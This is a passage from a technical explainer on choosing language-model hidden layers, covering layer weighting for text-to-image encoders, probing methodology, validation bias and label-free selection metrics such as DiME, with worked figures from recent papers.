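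*Semantic Routing* also tested FuseDiT, a design that reuses the keys and values from the language model's attention instead of its hidden states. It scored 60.95 on GenEval and 75.02 on GenAI-Bench. Its generator was smaller, with 1.7 billion parameters, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why one learned set can lose to equal weights

In *Semantic Routing*, learned layer weights scored 1.74 points lower than equal weights on GenEval and 0.51 points lower on GenAI-Bench. Learned weights should in principle do at least as well, because training could make them all equal. Differences in vector length can't explain the lower scores, because every layer was normalised first, though they may explain why scalar mixes did poorly in Ulanovski and colleagues' experiments.

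Li, Guan and colleagues attribute the loss to the blocks having different needs. A single set of weights has to compromise between 24 blocks, and the best compromise may be no better than an equal average. This explanation fits the success of separate sets, but it more easily explains why a single set would match the equal average than why it would do worse.

*GRAN-TED* offers a second explanation: the best weights change during training. A generator mostly learns the overall layout of pictures early on and fine detail later. If layout and detail call for different layers, the weights change accordingly, and the generator has to keep adapting to changing text vectors. When Li, Yang and colleagues tracked the weights, those of layers 5 to 8 rose and then fell, and the weight of the second-to-last layer was still rising after 200,000 steps.

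In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter image generator was trained for 144,000 steps with Qwen3-VL 8B as the text encoder. Layer weights that were trained for 96,000 steps and then fixed scored 77.01 on GenAI-Bench, compared with 76.17 for equal weights and 75.94 for weights trained throughout.

Freezing the weights therefore seems to help, but the gains are about a point or less and again come without a measure of variation between runs. Weights that change during training can't be the whole problem, because the separate sets of weights in *Semantic Routing* were also learned during training, with no freezing step, and they beat equal weights.

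A third possibility is that the training objective doesn't match what the tests measure. Training adjusts the layer weights to reduce the average error in removing noise, and most of that error concerns colours, textures and shapes. A layer that helps the generator draw exactly four apples may reduce that error very little, so training may give it less weight than an equal average would.

### Why weights that vary with time blur the picture

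Denoising a picture also moves from layout to detail, so different layers might be useful at different steps. In the time-dependent version of *Semantic Routing*, a small network computed the layer weights from $t$, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture. It learned to favour deeper layers at first and then shift towards shallower ones. The pictures were blurred and had the lowest style score of any version, but they matched GenAI-Bench prompts better than pictures made with the second-to-last layer.

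Li, Guan and colleagues trace the blur to a difference between training and use. In training, the generator sees a real picture mixed with noise in fixed proportions:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\text{noise} + t\,\text{picture}$$

so $t$ determines exactly how noisy the input is. In use, each input is the result of the generator's own earlier steps. Those steps also use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. The generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combines them as

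$$v = v_{\text{without}} + s\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

with $s = 6$ in these experiments. Guidance makes the picture emerge faster than the training schedule assumes. At $t = 0.5$, for example, it might already be as clean as a training example at 0.55. The weights depend only on $t$, so they still favour the layers suited to layout when the picture needs detail.

The researchers confirmed the first part of this account by measuring that, during generation, the unfinished pictures were closer to the final result than the training schedule implies for the same $t$. Their test of the second part is much weaker. They moved the time used for the weights forward by up to 0.02, which raised GenEval from 63.41 to 63.65 and GenAI-Bench from 76.20 to 76.46. Gains this small could easily be chance, and on GenEval the shift closed less than a tenth of the gap to equal weights.

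The generator also takes $t$ as an input in every version, so the mismatch affects them all. It seems to visibly damage the pictures only when the text vectors change quickly with $t$. In the version whose weights vary with both block and time, the text vectors changed much more slowly during denoising, and the pictures were not blurred.

Basing the layer weights on the unfinished picture as well as the timestep $t$ might avoid the problem. *Mixture of States* (2025) describes a router that uses both, along with the prompt. For each generator block, it picks the few text layers with the highest weights and adds them up in proportion to those weights. Such a router could in principle detect that a picture is cleaner than $t$ implies. Testing it with and without the picture as input, at several guidance strengths, would show whether it does.

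### Pictures drawn from intermediate layers

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) used a trained image generator to examine the intermediate layers of its text encoder. They took the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer, applied the encoder's final layer normalisation, and generated an image from the result without retraining either model. They did this at every fourth layer of two encoders, Deep Floyd's T5-XXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1's CLIP encoder, which was trained to match captions to images.

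In T5, which has 24 blocks, prompts for a single object began to produce correct pictures between layers 4 and 16. Prompts for an object with a colour needed layers 16 to 20, and prompts for two coloured objects needed layers 20 to 24. Earlier layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared by about layer 8, while rare ones mostly needed the top layers.

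This order agrees with the broad finding from BERT that features depending on the rest of the sentence become accessible in later layers. However, the method favours the last layer. The generator had learned to use only that layer, so an earlier layer could contain a relation in a form the generator can't use. The main results also include only prompts for which the last layer succeeded, so the curves must end at their highest point.

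When the last layer gave a wrong picture for a simple prompt, such as one object with a colour or two objects in a relation, an earlier layer had given a correct one in about 80% of cases. Some of these successes were luck, because several earlier layers each had a chance to succeed, but the last layer may also lose usable information. When the last layer failed on a rare animal or famous person, earlier layers rarely gave a correct picture either. Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoder lacked the necessary information.

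*Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) uses the early layers of Stable Diffusion 2.1's text encoder, on the grounds that they keep individual words more distinct. For one example prompt, it shows that the layers' cosine similarity to the final output rises over the first few layers and then levels off. *Diffusion Lens* found that images generated from the same encoder's layers kept changing well beyond that depth, so layers with high cosine similarity aren't necessarily interchangeable for the image generator.

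### What recent systems use

Despite these results, most systems still use one layer. In February 2026, Li, Guan and colleagues described using a single layer, usually the second-to-last, as standard practice.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) developed *i1*, a leading system with public weights, code and data, which uses the last layer of its text encoder. They ran more than 300 controlled experiments and selected T5Gemma-2B, the encoder half of an encoder-decoder model. It scored 84.7 on DPG-Bench, a test of detailed prompts, against 82.3 and 82.1 for two Qwen3-VL decoders. But they compared only the last layer of each encoder. In Wang and colleagues' study, T5 also beat Mistral when the last layer was used, but normalised averaging across layers put Mistral ahead. A decoder might therefore still outperform T5Gemma-2B if its middle layers were used.

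The adapter, a small trained network between the encoder and the generator, also made a large difference in i1. Replacing a simple adapter with one transformer block raised the DPG-Bench score from 84.7 to 86.3 and nearly doubled the score for writing text in pictures, from 0.211 to 0.414. Combining several encoders helped with the simple adapter, but most of that benefit disappeared with a larger one. Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether a larger adapter also reduces the benefit of combining layers. It might, because an adapter can convert the last layer's output into a more useful form, though it can't restore information that the layer has lost.

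The final i1 generator processes text and image tokens together in one sequence, with separate weights for each type, instead of using cross-attention. This design did better than cross-attention at every size tested. The text vectors enter once and each block then changes them, so later blocks no longer depend directly on the language model layer that the developer chose. Giving each block its own weights for the language model's layers has shown an advantage only with cross-attention, and it may matter less in a generator like this one.

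Some newer systems use every layer. *Squeezing Capacity from Multimodal Large Language Models for Subject-driven Generation* (2026) adapts the generator FLUX.1-dev to draw a particular subject from a reference picture. It replaces the generator's T5 vectors with the outputs of all 29 layers of InternVL3-8B, counting layer 0. A trained module with self-attention combines these outputs into one vector per token, using separate parameters for text and image tokens.

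## How can you choose layers for a new model?

The safest way to choose a layer for a new model is to test several on the task itself, because a layer number that works in one model can be far off in another. One forward pass produces the hidden states of every layer, so testing all of them often costs little more than testing one. A sensible procedure is:

1. Decide what the vectors have to reveal, and which token or pooling method will supply them.
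2. Divide the labelled examples into three sets: one for training probes, one for choosing between layers (validation) and one for the final score (test).
3. Score layers from the whole depth of the model on the validation set.
4. Compare the best single layer with the last layer, with normalised averaging and with a method that needs no hidden states.
5. Train layer weights only if a further gain would be worth the trouble, and keep them only if they beat everything in step 4.
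6. Score the winner once on the test set.
7. Repeat the comparison when the model changes.

### Decide on the property and the token

Different properties can have different best layers in the same model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, for three aspects of what a request requires. On validation data, the best layer was 36 for the aspect labelled source, 20 for transformation and 26 for world effect.

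If the property depends on the exact words, the best layer can be close to the bottom. In *Probe, Don't Prompt*, Poliakov and Shvai (2026) tried to detect which of 49 news sources a question mentions, so that a search system could look only at articles from those sources. They trained linear probes on every layer of four small decoders with 24 to 32 layers, and selected the best layer by cross-validation. It was between layers 1 and 4 in every model, below the 20% to 70% depth range that Skean and colleagues advise testing. This is probably because the source's name appears word for word in the question in 95.4% of cases.

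In the largest of these models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of layer. Poliakov and Shvai's probe did well at almost every layer when they averaged the hidden states of all tokens. When they used only the last token, accuracy peaked early, fell through the middle layers and recovered only at the final one. It makes sense to test pooling methods and layers together.

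In a long answer, the useful information may be in the middle of the text. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the hidden states of the exact answer tokens, such as the name of a city within a full sentence. The classifier outperformed existing methods.

### Test the whole depth

The layers that the developers of the translation metric BERTScore chose, using human ratings from 2016, show how much the best depth can vary between models. *BERTScore* (2019) recommends these, among others:

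| Model | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| BERT-large | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| RoBERTa-large | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI | 19 of 24 | 79% |
| XLNet-base | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| XLNet-large | 7 of 24 | 29% |

Someone who knew only the BERT results might have tried layer 18 of XLNet-large, which is eleven layers above its best one.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, ran a similar search on recent decoders. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions to get a direction in the vector space. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest along that direction. They tested seven depths in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 20% of the examples for validation. The best depths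 were between 56% and 70% of the way through the network.

The search covered only depths from 0.60 to 0.90, so these results don't show that earlier layers are worse. The 56% appears to be the lower end of that range, because 0.60 of 16 layers is 9.6, which rounds down to layer 9, or 56%. When the best layer is at the edge of the range, the search should continue beyond it.

For a model with 32 blocks, layers 1, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 31 and 32 would be a reasonable first set to test. Neighbouring layers are so similar that a skipped layer is rarely much better than the tested ones near it, and a second round can test the layers around the best one. A developer can try every layer from the start if each test only requires a linear probe. Even ten layers may be too many when each test requires training an image generator, in which case a text-only benchmark such as TED-6K can narrow the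 choice.

### Choose on one set and score on another

Reporting the same test scores that decided the choice of layer flatters the winner, as noted earlier, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose all the layers have a true accuracy of 70% and the test set has 400 examples. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of 7 scores would be about 3.1 points too high on average, and the best of 33 about 4.8 points too high. The real bias is smaller, because layers tested on the same examples make many of the same mistakes.

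*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this bias in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output when chosen on test data, but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. In 11 comparisons, an intermediate layer beat the output with either choice. The size of the bias may differ in language models, but the cause is the same.

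With few labelled examples, a single split can waste data or give an unlucky result. A good alternative is to choose the layer on four fifths of the evaluation problems, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this with 20 random splits, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) did. Counting how often each layer is chosen would also show how stable the choice is. Cross-validation still gives biased results if the same scores are used to choose the layer and to report its performance. Poliakov and Shvai used the same scores for both and acknowledge that this makes their results slightly optimistic.

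A layer chosen on validation data can still perform poorly on test data. For Llama 3.2 1B, Armstrong and colleagues' search selected a depth of 0.60, which reached 44.7% accuracy, although a depth of 0.75 reached 53.2%. A small validation set could easily cause such a miss. A larger validation set is a better remedy than switching to 0.75 after seeing this result, which would be choosing on test data again.

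To decide whether one layer is better than another, you can count the examples that only one of them gets right. Suppose that out of 400 examples, 30 are right only with layer 16 and 20 only with layer 24. Layer 16 leads by 10 examples, or 2.5 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{30+20}/400$, or 1.8 points, so the lead could be chance. When layers are this close, the lower one is usually the better choice because it needs less computation.

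### Compare simple methods before training weights

The last layer may well perform best in a finished embedding model, and normalised averaging did well for text-to-image models, so both are worth testing. For a fair comparison, the single layers need the same normalisation as the average.

The comparison should also include a method that doesn't use hidden states. Poliakov and Shvai compared their source detector with a search of each question for the 49 source names. The search found exactly the right set of sources for 88.0% of questions, compared with 90.9% for the best probe. The probe's advantage came entirely from questions that the article collection can't answer, for which the right set is empty. On the other questions, the search was slightly better, with 90.8% correct compared with the probe's 90.6%.

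A model's own answers can be a strong baseline too. On three knowledge benchmarks with 12 models, Armstrong and colleagues' hidden-state method always scored lower, by 3.4 to 26.0 points, than the best method that let the model pick a lettered option. But on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the hidden-state method did better for 11 of the 12 models.

Hidden states can also improve a baseline without replacing it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding them to an error detector based on the model's output raised its AUROC (which ranges from 0 to 1) by 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on multiple-choice questions. The gains were only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task where the output alone already worked very well.

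Trained layer weights are worth using only if they beat the best of these methods on validation data, and earlier results suggest they often won't. In Ulanovski and colleagues' classification tests, for example, the scalar mix performed worse than the best single layer every time. The weights should be learned from the training set, since training them on the validation set would give them an unfair advantage over the other methods.

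Selecting a few layers and concatenating them is another option. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, propose a method called LOES that does this with labels. It first fits a ridge probe to each layer and picks one that predicts the labels well. It then removes from every other layer whatever can be predicted from the chosen one:

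$$\tilde X_\ell = X_\ell - X_S\,(X_S^\top X_S + \varepsilon I)^{-1} X_S^\top X_\ell$$

Here $X_\ell$ holds layer $\ell$'s vectors for all the examples, $X_S$ holds the vectors for the layers chosen so far, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Each step adds the layer whose remainder $\tilde X_\ell$ best predicts the errors that are left. The score is also higher for layers whose vectors spread evenly over many directions, and lower for layers similar to those already chosen.

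On one image task, LOES reached 82.7%, compared with 76.8% for the last layer, 78.0% for learned weights and 79.3% for the last three layers concatenated. But the method has a weakness when it chooses more than two layers. After choosing each layer, it trains a probe on the original labels and adds the probe's predictions to a running total. If the first two layers each predict the labels well, the total is about twice what it should be, so the "errors" used to choose the third layer no longer reflect what the first two missed. LOES, like learned weights, is worth using on a new model only if it beats that model's best single layer.

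### Choosing without labels

Without labels, a developer can measure a general quality of each layer's vectors and hope it predicts performance. Skean and colleagues tried this with DiME, which measures whether the vectors for altered copies of a text stay matched. They made two copies of each text by splitting words, changing random characters and replacing letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard.

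At each layer, $K_A$ contains the similarities between all the texts in the first set of copies, and $K_B$ contains those in the second set. DiME compares the correct pairing of the two sets with random pairings:

$$\mathrm{DiME} = \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[S(K_A \circ \Pi K_B \Pi^\top)\big] - S(K_A \circ K_B)$$

$S$ is the matrix-based entropy defined earlier, $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and $\Pi$ shuffles the texts. Suppose there are four texts. The first two share one vector, the last two share another at right angles to it, and the copies preserve this pattern exactly. With the correct pairing, the entropy is 1 bit. A random shuffle keeps the two groups intact a third of the time, giving 1 bit, and otherwise breaks them up, giving 2 bits. The average is 1.67 bits, so DiME is 0.67 bits. If the two sets of copies had nothing in common, the correct pairing would give about the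 same entropy as a random one, so DiME would be about zero.

Skean and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest DiME for each task. They also tried dataset entropy and InfoNCE, a loss that is low when each copy is easy to match with its partner. The average scores on the 32 MTEB tasks were:

| How the layer was chosen | Pythia 410M | LLM2Vec 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, using labels | 52.0 | 66.3 |
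| Last layer | 45.5 | 63.9 |
| Lowest DiME | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| Lowest InfoNCE | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| Lowest dataset entropy | 48.1 | 50.4 |

Choosing a layer with DiME improved the score by 3.0 points over the last layer in Pythia, just under half the gain possible with labels, but lowered it by 3.9 points in LLM2Vec. Only choosing with InfoNCE improved on the last layer in both models, and by less than a point.

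Choosing the layer with the lowest DiME is surprising, because better matching should raise DiME. A low value might still mark a good layer because DiME is also zero when every text's vector is at right angles to all the others, even if the copies match perfectly. Skean and colleagues justify the choice by the negative correlation between DiME and task scores, but they needed labels to find it. The correlation might be positive in another model, so the method isn't fully independent of labels.

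Labelling a few hundred examples is probably a better way to choose a layer. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) describes a method that amplifies one layer during generation so that the model relies more on the text it was given. Using 500 labelled examples was enough to choose that layer reliably. A label-free method picked the same layer in two Llama models but generally gave somewhat worse results.

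### Storage and computation

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token needs

$$32 \times 4096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes} = 256 \text{ KiB}$$

for all 32 layers, or 8 KiB for one. Saving every token of 2,000 texts with 500 tokens each would therefore take about 244 GiB. Pooling each text before saving it reduces this to 500 MiB, which is small enough to test all the layers on a laptop. To compare several pooling methods, a developer can compute and save each version during the same forward pass.

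After the choice, an index of 10 million documents would take about 76 GiB with one layer and 2.4 TiB with all 32 concatenated.

The model only has to run as far as the highest layer in use. Stopping at layer 16 of 32 saves about half of the block computation and lets a developer leave the upper blocks out of memory. Averaging all the layers saves nothing, because it needs the last one. Poliakov and Shvai's detector needs only 3% to 13% of each model's layers, though they didn't measure how much time this saves. If the model has to generate an answer anyway, as in error detection, using an early layer saves little computation.

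### When the model changes

Fine-tuning alone can change which layer works best. In the *BERTScore* table, the best layer for RoBERTa-large moves from 17 to 19 after fine-tuning. A new pooling method or prompt can also change the best layer. The previously chosen layer is a good starting point, but the first round of a new search should still cover the model's full depth.

Differences in how software numbers and normalises layers can look like differences between models. In a model with 28 blocks, a relative depth of 0.7 gives 19.6, which rounds down to 19. If the code counts blocks from zero, the output of block 19 is entry 20 in the list of hidden states, because entry 0 holds the input embeddings. Some software also applies the model's final normalisation only to the last entry, so a comparison with the last layer may partly measure the effect of normalisation.

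Repeating a layer search on the same model may select a different layer. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares six models on how well a probe can tell working programs from faulty ones. When the researchers recomputed the layer curves, the peak was at a different layer from the original choice in five of the six models. Saving every layer's validation scores, the data split and the normalisation makes it easier to tell whether such a shift matters.
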